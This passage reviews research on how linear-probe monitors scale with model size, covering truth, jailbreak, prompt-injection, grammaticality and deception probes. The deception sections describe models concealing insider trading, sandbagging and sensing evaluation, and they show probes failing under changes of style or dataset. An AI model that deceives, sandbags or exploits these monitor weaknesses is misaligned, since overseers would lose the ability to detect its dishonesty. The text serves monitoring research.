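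The differences in level are at least as informative. An 8-billion-parameter model on the Qwen3.5 curve has about the same error as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Something other than parameter count must explain this, most likely training. Wu and Wei followed OLMo-3 through pre-training with the last-token probe. In the 7B model, the error on truth was 0.286 after 10,000 steps, 0.151 at the end of the first stage of training and 0.111 in the released version. In the 32B model, it was 0.177 after 15,000 steps, higher than in the released 7B model, and 0.072 in the released version. Over this range, training affected error more than a fourfold difference in size did.

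The parameter count N is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One such Qwen3.5 model, with 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active per token, had a probe error of 0.044. The Qwen3.5 family's curve gives an error of 0.028 at 35 billion parameters and 0.089 at 3 billion.

In Qwen2.5, the chat versions had lower probe error than the base versions at all seven sizes, by 13–40% at 100,000 labels. The improvement was so large at small label counts that the curves fitted to the base models overestimated the chat models' error by 0.084 on average. The chat models' error still followed a power law, with a slightly steeper slope than the base models'.

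### Differences between tasks

The same form fits the other five tasks. These are the constants for CC++ on Qwen2.5.

| Task | A | α | Error after each doubling | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.054 | 0.412 | × 0.75 | 112 |
| Sycophancy | 0.115 | 0.411 | × 0.75 | 1,326 |
| Truth | 0.147 | 0.216 | × 0.86 | 3,427 |
| Jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.207 | × 0.87 | 2,135 |
| Prompt injection | 0.093 | 0.189 | × 0.88 | 111 |
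| Policy violation | 0.129 | 0.162 | × 0.89 | 2,388 |

The error fell with size in all 30 combinations of the six tasks and five model families, although α was as low as 0.04 for policy violation on Gemma-4. Noisy labels may partly explain that flat slope. The policy labels come from a mixture of human votes, category lists and judgements by language models, and Wu and Wei suspect that they are noisier than the labels for the other tasks. If one label in twenty were wrong at random, even a perfect probe would have a measured error of 0.05 at any model size. The fitted error for policy violation at 72B is only 0.064.

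The truth and sycophancy tests draw on the same facts. A probe can fail on truth because the model may not know the fact, or because it may know the fact without representing truth in a linearly readable way. For sycophancy, Wu and Wei kept only the facts that the chat version of the smallest model judged correctly in both the true and the false form. Fitted error is lower on sycophancy than on truth by 0.017 in the smallest model (0.154 against 0.171) and by 0.038 in the largest (0.020 against 0.058). If ignorance were the main obstacle, the filter should have helped the smallest model most, so something besides knowledge seems to improve with size. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests also format the statements differently, and a model that guessed at random would pass the filter on a quarter of the facts.

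Wu and Wei tested whether the curves are useful in practice by fitting them to at least the three smallest models in a family and predicting the error of the next size up. At the highest label count, 72% of the 72 predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. This accuracy partly reflects how little error changes between neighbouring sizes. Simply assuming the same error as the previous model gave a prediction within 25% of the measured error in 49% of cases, compared with 72% for the power law. Predictions of the whole label curve were less accurate, with 47% within 0.02. A team could use the method to estimate how well a monitor will work on the next model in a family, though predictions well beyond the measured sizes are riskier.

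### Features that level off

Factual self-awareness follows a different pattern. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) tested whether a probe can detect, before a model answers, that it will recall a fact such as a film's director. They labelled a fact "known" if more of the correct answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most likely tokens than among the least likely 30% of its vocabulary, and "forgotten" if the reverse was true. The results for the Pythia family were as follows.

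| Model | AUROC | Probe accuracy | Baseline accuracy | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.551 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.000 |
| 1.4B | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.028 |
| 6.9B | 0.857 | 0.827 | 0.746 | 0.081 |
| 12B | 0.846 | 0.794 | 0.674 | 0.120 |

From 1.4B upwards, the probe's accuracy fell, but its gain over the baseline grew because the baseline fell faster. The baseline guesses "forgotten" every time, which was usually right for the smaller models because most facts had that label. It was right less often for larger models, where the label was less common. AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common each label is, hardly changed after 1.4B. In Gemma 2 it was 0.896 at 2B and 0.903 at 9B. Tamoyan and colleagues take the growing gain as evidence that larger models develop more robust representations, but the feature is close to unreadable in a very small model, readable in a moderately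 sized one, and not much more readable after that.

The labels may explain why this curve flattens and the one for truth does not. Tamoyan and colleagues labelled the facts separately for each model according to what that model could recall, so knowing more facts does not in itself reduce probe error, whereas it does on Wu and Wei's truth task. Wu and Wei's sycophancy results suggest that knowledge is not the whole explanation, but it could be a substantial part.

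*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found a similar threshold for a feature that depends on the prompt rather than on stored facts. The probe had to identify which of several items in the prompt went with a given item. Its final accuracy was at or barely above chance in Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, and 0.65–0.71 in those with a billion or more, with no clear advantage for the largest. In a second family, OLMo-2, the probe reached 2.33 times chance at 1B parameters but only 1.58 times chance at 13B. The released code does not include the program that produced the OLMo-2 numbers, so readers cannot check how comparable they are.

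Probe error falls steadily but slowly for other features. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes on 60 models to predict the difficulty of mathematics and programming problems. They measured success by the rank correlation ρ between predicted and actual difficulty, where 1 is a perfect ordering, and fitted a power law with exponent α to the gap 1 − ρ. For competition mathematics, ρ rose from 0.82 to about 0.89 as models grew, and α was 0.045, so each doubling of size closed only 3% of the remaining gap. α was 0.066 for programming problems and 0.020 for school mathematics.

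Lugoloobi and Russell note that the difficulty scores for school mathematics came from language models' success rates, while the other two sets used human results. They conclude that models represent human difficulty more consistently. But the same pattern would appear if the school mathematics scores were noisier, because noise limits how accurate any probe can be. They also call the trend for competition mathematics strong, but model size explained only 40% of the variation in the logarithm of the gap there, and 12% in school mathematics. A looser fit is expected when one line covers models from many families, because the level of Wu and Wei's curves varied considerably between families.

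The same caution applies to *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, in which Chaudhary, Su and colleagues report a power law for probes that detect whether a model is in a test or in real use. Their 15 models range from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters but come from four families, an average of fewer than four sizes per family. The slope within a family is hard to estimate from so few sizes, as the short series of Qwen2.5 models showed.

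Scale can also be measured by capability instead of parameter count. *Did you lie* tested four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts told the models to lie, every detector tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41–0.71 between detection performance and a general capability index. The detectors that read activations did much worse on models fine-tuned to lie, so the upward trend held only for prompted lies.

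### One feature at a time

Each of these curves tracks a single feature, but a falling error does not show that the probe is detecting that feature. In *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, the AUROC for deception in Llama models rose from 0.863 at 1 billion parameters to 0.908 at 3 billion and 0.936 at 8 billion when the test examples came from the same dataset as the training examples. On other deception datasets, the average over five models was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. Something in each dataset was easier to detect in the larger models, but it was not a feature that all the datasets shared.

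Surface cues may also become easier to read as models grow, so a falling probe error doesn't show that the abstract feature became more accessible relative to those cues, even when the probe does read that feature. Wu and Wei's data can't show whether it did, because their minimal pairs hold length, topic and style fixed, leaving no curves for those features to compare with the one for truth. They also didn't compute codelengths, so their results don't give the ratio MDL(cue)/MDL(intended).

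The general harm and jailbreak tasks show why falling error curves are hard to compare. They use largely the same requests, but the jailbreak task wraps or encodes them. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the fitted error falls from 0.072 to 0.009 for general harm and from 0.199 to 0.071 for jailbreak. The difference between the two errors halves, from 0.127 to 0.062, but the ratio of jailbreak error to general harm error rises from under three to almost eight. Whether jailbreak appears to be catching up or falling behind therefore depends on whether we compare differences or ratios. The same problem would arise for sentiment and length if their errors followed these curves.

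## Surface and abstract features compared across model sizes

Researchers can test whether abstract features become more linearly accessible relative to surface features as models grow by probing both in the same models, or by probing an abstract feature on data where surface cues can't help. Few studies have done either at several model sizes, and their results depend considerably on which layer and token they probed.

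### Word identity and inflection

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, measured two features of the same words in 25 models with 110 million to 8 billion parameters. These were the lexeme, the dictionary word that "walk" and "walked" share, and inflection, the grammatical form that "walked" and "jumped" share. The lexeme is close to a surface feature, because a list of word forms would nearly always identify it. Inflection is more abstract because thousands of words share the same form, although an ending such as "-ed" often reveals it.

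At each layer, Li and Subramani fitted a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. In English, lexeme accuracy started at 0.8–1.0 and fell with depth, while inflection accuracy stayed at about 0.9–1.0 in every layer. Lexeme accuracy fell most in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25.

Size mattered mainly for lexemes. Among decoders, which are models that continue a text, those above 5 billion parameters kept higher lexeme accuracy in their deep layers than smaller ones. If abstract features displaced surface ones as models grew, the larger decoders should have had lower lexeme accuracy. But this is weak evidence about size, because the smaller models (GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5) and the larger ones (Pythia, OLMo-2 and Llama 3.1) come from different families. Inflection was also so readable everywhere that even a real improvement would barely show.

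Selectivity was near zero for lexemes and 0.4–0.6 for inflection, which Li and Subramani take as a sign that the lexeme probes relied on surface correlations. But the control task almost guarantees near-zero selectivity for lexemes, because lexeme labels are nearly as arbitrary as the random ones. Li and Subramani also note that lexemes far outnumber inflectional categories and that rare words cause most of the errors, so part of the gap may exist because lexemes are harder to predict.

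The paper describes word identity as becoming increasingly nonlinear in deeper layers. But a probe with a hidden layer did only slightly better than the linear one, so the information may have been partly lost rather than encoded nonlinearly. That probe had just 64 hidden units for thousands of lexemes, so its result can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Layers where word identity is harder to read do not necessarily represent meaning better. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to name the token at each position and tested the same layers on tasks that depend on meaning, such as classification and retrieval. Performance on both dropped around the middle of the network. These layers were also the most likely to place a sentence's activations no closer to a paraphrase than to a sentence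 with similar words but a different meaning. Wording can evidently influence activations strongly even where a probe struggles to identify the words.

### Spelling, with and without a question

A word's last letter is a surface feature, but whether it becomes more readable with model size depends on which token the probe reads. Acharya and colleagues first probed the word's own tokens in a sentence that doesn't call for the letter, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence". They then probed the final token of a prompt that the letter would complete, such as "The last letter of the word 'cat' is". The first probe measures what the model stores with the word, because information flows only forward and no earlier text requests the letter.

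Across the 16 models, this stored spelling raised accuracy on the last letter by an average of 0.314 over what word length and the set of letters could predict. About 70% of it was already in the token embedding, the vector the model looks up before its first layer. The amount of stored spelling did not grow reliably with model size. Its correlation with log parameter count was 0.47 for the last letter, just short of significance, and close to zero for the first letter and the most frequent letter.

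At the final token, however, asking the question made the letter more readable, and this effect grew with model size. The table shows how much the effect grew, in accuracy, for each tenfold increase in parameters.

| Feature | All layers | First quarter of layers | Second half of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter | 0.126 | −0.014 | 0.162 |
| Most frequent letter | 0.192 | −0.003 | 0.202 |
| Letter at a given position | 0.140 | −0.011 | 0.138 |
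| Letter before a given letter | 0.094 | 0.004 | 0.091 |

All of the growth came from later layers. In Qwen3-0.6B, the last letter was less readable at the final token than at the word (0.257 above the baseline compared with 0.307). In Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, it was more readable at the final token (0.434 compared with 0.344). Only about 30% of the effect on the last letter remained when the prompt asked a different question about the same word. The result for the letter before a given letter is the least certain, because that probe exceeded the baseline in only 3 of the 16 models.

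A linear probe can't show whether the larger models compute more, combine information from several tokens, or put the letter into a more linear form. But the same surface feature stayed flat with model size at one token and grew at another, which rules out a simple division where surface features are fixed early and only abstract ones improve with size. Most probe studies test only the last token, where a feature's growth may depend on whether the prompt requires it.

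### Grammaticality with surface cues controlled

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, studied grammaticality, an abstract feature, and tried to rule out the surface cues that go with it. They fitted mass-mean probes, the kind that Marks and Tegmark used for truth in Llama-2, at the final layer and final token of 25 base models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained the probes on 1,600 sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested them on BLiMP, a collection of 67 datasets that each cover one type of contrast, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump".

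Li and Kim counted a probe as successful on a dataset if it was significantly more accurate than probes fitted to shuffled labels and the difference was at least five percentage points. Probes succeeded on 9 of the 67 datasets (13.4%) in the smallest model, Pythia-14m, on 63 (94.0%) in Qwen3-14B, and on at least 27 in every other model. Parameter count predicted the number of successes better than anything else they examined.

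Counting successes makes the improvement look larger than it is, since a dataset that rises from four to six points above the shuffled probes changes from a failure to a success. Accuracy was still modest for the largest models. In a related test, five of the best models averaged about 67% on English sentences.

Li and Kim then checked whether the probes were detecting something other than grammar.

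- **Probability.** Models usually assign grammatical sentences a higher probability, so a probe might detect that instead. Li and Kim refitted the probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.
- **Plausibility.** Probes fitted to sensible sentences lost an average of 1.1 points on sentences that made no sense, and about 90% of their successes carried over.
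- **Length and shared words.** Probes did somewhat better when the training and test datasets were similar in these respects, but accuracy stayed well above that of the shuffled probes after a correction for similarity.
- **Acceptability.** Sentences can also seem odd because they are false, implausible or hard to picture. Removing the directions for such properties from the probe changed little, whereas removing the average direction of other grammaticality probes left it unable to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

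Probes on the smallest models lost the most successes when Li and Kim broke the link between grammaticality and probability or removed the acceptability directions. This is some of the best evidence that abstract features become more accessible relative to the properties they correlate with as models grow, because it suggests that a grammaticality probe depends less on those properties in a larger model. But the probes on small models also exceeded the five-point threshold by the least, so a disturbance of the same size would have pushed more of them below it anyway.

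Li and Kim also made a comparison that doesn't depend on that threshold. For each pair of sentences, they checked whether the probe scored the grammatical one higher and whether the model gave it a higher probability. The probe picked the grammatical sentence less often than the model's probabilities did in small models, by up to 13.4 points, but more often in some larger models, by up to 6.9 points. The probe's accuracy at the final layer therefore improved faster with scale than the models' preference for grammatical sentences, which suggests that better knowledge of grammar doesn't fully explain why grammaticality becomes easier to read from that layer.

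Probes can read some abstract features accurately even in small models. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) examined sentences with subject control, such as "Anna promised Ben to leave", where the reader must infer that Anna is the one leaving. In a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, a probe reached an accuracy of 0.903, although the model answered only 25% of the questions correctly. The best probe on the 14-billion-parameter version reached 1.000.

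Without controls like those of Li and Kim, a growing cue can be mistaken for a growing abstract feature, as with the deception probes that failed on other datasets. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) probed for writers' language proficiency. The probes generally became more accurate with model size, but no model was consistently the best on collections of texts that the probes had not been trained on. The probes may have relied on cues specific to each collection, such as its topics.

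### A wider range of features

Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) had earlier made a much broader comparison in *Holmes*, using linear probes on the last layer of 59 models, across 208 datasets. They divided the datasets into morphology (the form of words), syntax, semantics, reasoning and discourse, and examined trends with size in two model families, Pythia and T5. Results for morphology and syntax started low, jumped once the models passed 0.5 billion parameters in Pythia and 1 billion in T5, and then improved slowly. Results for the other three types started higher and rose steadily.

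These curves show win rates, or how often a model beat the others, not how accurate its probes were. If all 59 models scored between 0.80 and 0.81 on a dataset, the best would still win every comparison. The higher starting point for semantics shows only that small models lost less often on semantics. In absolute terms, the probes did better on morphology and syntax. *Holmes* can therefore show that each type of feature becomes more readable, but not which type improves the most. It also offers little comparison with surface features such as length, because nearly all of its datasets concern abstract features.

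*Holmes* also shows that comparisons across architectures can be misleading. Encoders such as BERT read a text in both directions, so every token's vector can draw on the whole sentence. Probes for the part of speech of common words were more accurate on a BERT model with 110 million parameters than on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, a decoder.

*Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) probed five encoders with 0.3 to 0.6 billion parameters and five decoders with 14 to 32 billion for 58 word features, most of them based on human ratings or reaction times. In both groups, word frequency was most readable in early layers, while concreteness and valence (whether a word feels positive or negative) peaked later. The order was similar across a hundredfold range of sizes, but all the small models were encoders and all the large ones were decoders, so the study can't isolate the effect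 of size.

Its more useful finding here is that no feature reached its highest selectivity at the final layer of any model, and that decoders lost substantial selectivity there. The final layer prepares the prediction of the next token, which may make other information harder to read. Li and Kim probed only that layer, as did Waldis and colleagues. If the loss differs between small and large models, part of the trends they reported comes from the choice of layer.

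### Linear and nonlinear dimensionality

Another approach is to count the dimensions the activations occupy, without choosing particular features. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) uses two such counts. The linear dimension is the number of perpendicular directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the activations. The nonlinear, or intrinsic, dimension is the number of independent quantities needed to locate a point. A coiled wire has a linear dimension of three because it extends in all three directions of space, but an intrinsic dimension of one because the distance along the wire is enough to locate any point on it.

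The intrinsic dimension can be estimated from each point's two nearest neighbours. If r₁ and r₂ are the distances to them and the points are spread evenly nearby, then

P(r₂ / r₁ > μ) = μ^(−I),

where I is the intrinsic dimension. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points on a line, a quarter of those on a surface, and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. Fitting I to the observed ratios gives the estimate.

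The test sentences followed a fixed template with 12 slots and 50 possible words for each. In the less varied datasets, neighbouring slots were tied together, so that choosing one word also fixed the next. Each dataset also had a copy with the words of every sentence in random order, which destroys the meaning but keeps the vocabulary. The models were seven sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, plus Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

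The linear dimension grew in proportion to the length of the activation vectors (a correlation above 0.99) and reached the thousands in large models. The intrinsic dimension stayed in the tens or below at every size. Shuffling the words raised the linear dimension and sharply lowered the intrinsic one. In seven of the nine models, the linear dimension also closely followed the dataset's size after compression with gzip, a program that detects repeated strings without processing their meaning. The intrinsic dimension did not follow the compressed size. Lee and colleagues conclude that the linear dimension reflects the form of the text and the intrinsic dimension its meaning.

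The part of the geometry that tracks wording expands with model size, which fits Li and Subramani's finding that word identity lasts longer in the deep layers of larger decoders. The quantity that tracks meaning hardly changes. These results complicate the idea that larger models discard surface detail to make room for abstractions.

Meaning can still be linearly readable, and may become more so as models grow, because the number of dimensions measures how many ways the activations vary, not how clearly any one feature stands out. For example, truth could become far easier to read along a single direction while adding at most one to a linear dimension in the thousands. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) found that probes decoded meaning best around the layers where the intrinsic dimension peaked, whereas how well they decoded surface features showed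 no relation to that peak. The link between linear dimension and compressed size also exists before training, so some of it comes from the architecture rather than from what a larger model has learned.

### When a narrowing gap is a ceiling effect

Even a study that probed length and sentiment in the same models, at the same layers and with plenty of labels, could find the gap between them shrinking for an uninteresting reason. Suppose both probe errors follow power laws with the same exponent. Then

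E(sentiment) − E(length) = (A(sentiment) − A(length)) · N^(−α).

The difference between the sentiment and length probes' errors shrinks as the models grow, but the ratio of the errors stays the same, so by that measure sentiment is not catching up with length. When the length probe is saturated, the difference is even more misleading, because only the sentiment score can still rise.

A logit scale replaces accuracy p with the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which stretches differences close to 1. Suppose that from a smaller model to a larger one, accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.99 for length and from 0.75 to 0.97 for sentiment. The accuracy gap narrows from 0.15 to 0.02, but the odds of a correct answer are about three times as high for length in both models, so the gap on the logit scale stays almost the same.

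Saturation also produced the trend that Acharya and colleagues first saw in the gap between the accuracy of the probes and that of the models' own answers. For the last letter, that gap fell from 0.424 in the three smallest models to 0.013 in the three largest, and it correlated strongly with model size (−0.81). But the probes on the largest models were already at 0.99–1.00, so the gap could close only if the models' own answers became more accurate. On the logit scale, the correlation was −0.31 and no longer significant, and they dropped the claim, as they had committed to do before seeing the data.

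Their result on stored spelling is less exposed to this objection. The probe at the word's own tokens averaged about 0.86 for the last letter and 0.61 for the most frequent letter, so both scores had room to rise with size, but they did not do so reliably. The objection applies more strongly to the first letter, whose score was close to the maximum in every model when the question was in the prompt. Li and Kim avoid the problem because they have no surface score that could saturate, and accuracy on grammaticality was far from perfect even in their best models. They show that an abstract feature becomes more readable as models grow when surface cues are controlled for, but not that it improves faster than length or word identity would.

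In Li and Subramani's study, the ceiling affects the more abstract feature, inflection, which scored 0.9–1.0 throughout. Only word identity could differ much between models, so a reader who looked at the gap alone might think that surface features gain with model size. The win rates in *Holmes* do not hit a ceiling as long as models can be ranked, but they do not show how large the differences are.

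Codelength would help because it can distinguish two features even when the probes for both reach perfect accuracy. Waldis and colleagues computed it to check that their probes were reliable, but did not use it to compare features across model sizes. None of these studies tracks the ratio MDL(cue)/MDL(intended) as models grow. The evidence for a general shift towards abstract features is therefore thin. In fine-tuning experiments with many competing features, the ranking of features by probe strength barely changed between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters.

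## Whether one direction carries a concept across contexts

Researchers can also separate abstract features from surface cues by fitting a probe on one dataset and applying it, without refitting, to another where the cues differ. A probe that detects the abstract feature should still work on the second dataset, which researchers call transfer. For example, the film site could fit a sentiment probe on film reviews and apply it to complaints about late trains.

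A probe that doesn't transfer may score near 0.5 on the new data or well below it, which means that it ranks the new examples in reverse. Suppose that in two datasets, A and B, truth shifts the activations by s along a direction u. A cue shifts them by c along a perpendicular direction v, but it accompanies the true statements in A and the false ones in B. If u and v have length 1, the mass-mean directions are

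θ(A) = s·u + c·v and θ(B) = s·u − c·v.

Their dot product, s² − c², is the average amount by which a probe from A scores B's true statements above its false ones. The probe transfers if truth shifts the activations more than the cue does, performs at chance if the two shifts are equal, and tends to score false statements above true ones if the cue's shift is larger. Fitting one probe on both datasets cancels the cue, because the average of the two directions is s·u. Transfer can therefore fail even if the model has a shared direction, because the first dataset may not separate that direction from the cue.

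### Truth in three sizes of Llama-2

In a 2023 study of Llama-2, Marks and Tegmark wrote sets of simple true and false statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. Each set followed a fixed template, and some sets negated the statements with "not". They then plotted the model's activations along the two perpendicular directions in which the activations varied most.

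When they plotted "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together, the statements in the 7-billion-parameter model clustered by surface traits, such as the presence of the token "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for the two sets. In the 70B model, both sets separated along a common direction. The formula gives the 13B result for a strong cue. The bigger number comes first in a true "larger than" statement and second in a true "smaller than" statement, so a model that represents "the first number is bigger" more strongly than truth will separate the two sets in opposite directions.

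Marks and Tegmark concluded that small models represent surface characteristics, while large ones linearly represent more general concepts, potentially including truth. Their transfer results only partly support this. Probes transferred better in the 13B and 70B models than in the smallest model, but neither of the larger two was consistently better than the other. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares the published accuracies of Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probes with those of classifiers that saw only the words and letter sequences of each statement, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

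| Training data | Test data | Wording only | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

The first two rows are good evidence for an abstract feature. Knowing which number words make a comparison true doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary, yet the probes transferred almost perfectly. They transferred equally well in both models, so any benefit from size was already present at 13B.

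In the third row, the 13B probe did nearly as badly as the wording classifier, which got every statement wrong because its cues had reversed. The 70B probe did better, but only reached about chance. The common direction in the 70B plot came from analyzing both sets together, and fitting a probe on one set alone evidently didn't recover it. In the last row, accuracy fell from well above chance with the smaller model to below chance with the larger one. Scores within a single dataset would not have shown any of this, since Garg found that wording alone classifies held-out number comparisons with 97–99% accuracy.

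A truth probe might also be detecting text to which the model assigns a high probability. Marks and Tegmark could test this because negation reverses the usual relationship between truth and probability. A model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", so the false statement is more probable. Across the negated translations, truth correlated with the 70B model's log probability at −0.89. Probes fitted to probable and improbable text did worse than chance on some datasets like these, whereas the truth probes in the second row of the table were almost always right.

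The direction fitted on both kinds of number comparison classified translations equally well in the 13B and 70B models, but the larger model's answers depended on it more. When Marks and Tegmark added this direction to the activations while the model judged false translations, the effect was 0.26 in the 13B model and 0.66 in the 70B model, on the 0-to-1 scale of their other interventions. With the direction fitted on plain and negated statements about cities, the effects were similar (0.85 and 0.81).

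A successful intervention in one context also doesn't show what a direction represents in another. In the 13B model, intervening along the direction fitted only on "larger than" statements had an effect of 0.71 on translations, but the same direction misclassified almost every "smaller than" statement.

Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, so they could not distinguish truth from related features such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable". They also studied only one model family and warned that some results may not hold for other families. They could not explain why probes fitted to text probability affected the model's answers so strongly, or why mass-mean probes trained on plain and negated statements about cities performed poorly overall in the 70B model.

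### The same change within one model

The shift from opposite to shared directions also happens across the layers of a single model. In the 13B Llama-2, true and false city statements separated along opposite directions for plain and negated statements in early layers, then along perpendicular directions, and finally along the same direction. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi traced this shift through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026). A probe fitted on plain city statements was nearly perfect on other plain ones from layer 4. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and it transferred well only from the middle layers onward.

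Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along a direction that flips with negation and how much lay along a general direction that doesn't. At layer 7, the shares were about 0.38 and 0.1, respectively. At layer 12, both were about 0.33, and after that the general direction dominated.

A model with 8 billion parameters can thus contain a direction tied to sentence form at one layer and a direction that isn't at another. Comparing models at only one layer each may therefore make a model seem to lack a general direction that it has at a different layer. This is less of a concern for the Llama-2 plots, since Marks and Tegmark report that their choice among the middle layers made little qualitative difference.

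It is less clear how widely the general direction applies. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of sums and of statements that require counting became readable only in later layers. *No Answer Needed* (2025) fitted probes to predict from a question alone whether the model would answer it correctly. A direction found on trivia questions transferred to other factual questions, but its predictions stayed near chance on school mathematics no matter how many labelled examples the probe was trained on. Model size made a clear difference on one dataset, where only the 70B model had a large advantage.

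*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) goes further and describes most pairs of truthfulness probes as nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.5. That threshold is loose. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so 0.4 would indicate considerable overlap. A logistic probe's direction also shifts away from other features that vary in its training data, so two probes for the same feature can point in different directions. Transfer scores are better evidence than angles, and in this study too, they were poor except between probes with similar directions.

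### Deception in a different style

Unlike truth, deception depends partly on what the speaker believes. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. For the main dataset, the models answered factual questions after being told either to be honest or to give false answers. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 in every model when the test answers were in the same neutral style as the training answers.

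Kumar then changed the style in eight ways, including pirate speech, slang, sarcasm and academic prose. In a second test, Kumar included four of these styles in the probe's training data and evaluated the probe on the other four.

| Training data | Test data | 4B AUROC | 27B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral style | Neutral style | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Neutral style | Eight other styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
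| Neutral and four other styles | Four unseen styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The narrowly trained probe failed on new styles at both model sizes. The larger model's probe did worse on those styles, though it scored better on neutral text. With varied training data, the two models were almost equal, and Kumar concludes that the apparent decline with size is an artifact of the training data. This fits the idea that style cues cancel out in varied data, leaving the probe less opportunity to rely on features tied to one style. The larger model may contain more such features for a probe to use, but that explanation is speculative because Kumar tried the varied training at only two sizes.

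Kumar also rejects the idea that deception has a single linear direction, partly because a probe restricted to the direction in which activations vary most had an AUROC of only 0.61–0.80, while one that could combine the top five such directions exceeded 0.90 in every model. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because any linear probe scores activations along a single direction, however many components it combines, and the probes with near-perfect scores were linear. The test shows only that the deception direction is not the one with the most variation.

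The transfer results are a better argument against a single direction that works across contexts. Probes fitted on one deception dataset did poorly on others, and for the 12B and 27B models Kumar checked that the choice of layer was not the cause. No dataset yielded a direction that worked on all of them. But the probes trained on varied styles show that one direction can work across many ways of speaking.

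It is unclear what that direction represents. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may not have been deceptive, because models told to answer falsely sometimes answered correctly. The probes may have been detecting the instruction to lie rather than the lie. Glover's *Caught and Corrected* studied deception that models produced without being told to. A mass-mean direction separated deceptive from honest responses within a scenario with AUROCs of 0.84, 0.97 and 0.92 in the 4B, 12B and 27B Gemma 3 models, and 0.92 in a 70B Llama model. A single direction could therefore separate the two, but AUROC did not rise steadily with model size, and scores within a scenario do not test whether the direction transfers to other scenarios.

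Probes seem to transfer much better across topics than across styles. *Rift* (2026) found perfect transfer between lies about geography, science and history in a model with just 1.5 billion parameters. But probes trained on geography and tested on science had an AUROC of at least 0.965 at every layer, including the earliest, so they may be relying on a simple cue shared by all three topics. *Rift* did not test transfer between formats.

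### Deception in a different situation

The best transfer results for deception come from a large model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on it using either contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, or simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as concealing insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probe detected 95–99% of deceptive responses. They still considered this insufficient as a robust defence.

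Deception probes on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters averaged 0.468 on unfamiliar datasets. The test used the same role-playing, insider-trading and sandbagging data as the test of the 70B model, but model size was not the only difference. The small models processed responses that the 70B model had written, and their probes used different tokens and a different fitting procedure.

A follow-up, *a deception probe result changed when i averaged different*, shows that a probe's score can depend heavily on which tokens are used. The probe was trained on role-playing responses and tested on sandbagging responses in Llama-3.2-3B. Averaging activations over the whole response gave an AUROC of 0.221, which indicates a strongly reversed ranking, while averaging over only the last four tokens gave 0.577. When each response was replaced with a fixed sentence stating the selected answer, the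 whole-response AUROC rose to 0.428 and the last-four-token AUROC fell to 0.385.

The sandbagging data also had a shortcut, because an item's source question set predicted its label with an AUROC of 0.946. A probe's score on such data may not reflect whether it detects deception, so the gap between the small models and the 70B model can't be attributed to size.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives a better comparison by running similar tests on an 8B and a 70B Llama model. In the 70B model, probes transferred well between five types of truth. Probes trained on sycophancy did not transfer to those five, and a probe trained on lies that go against what the situation calls for reached only about 0.28. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a shared direction existed even where probes trained on single datasets missed it. The 8B model showed a similar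 pattern. Later training made more difference than model size, as probes transferred between sycophancy and the other types much better in base models than in chat models.

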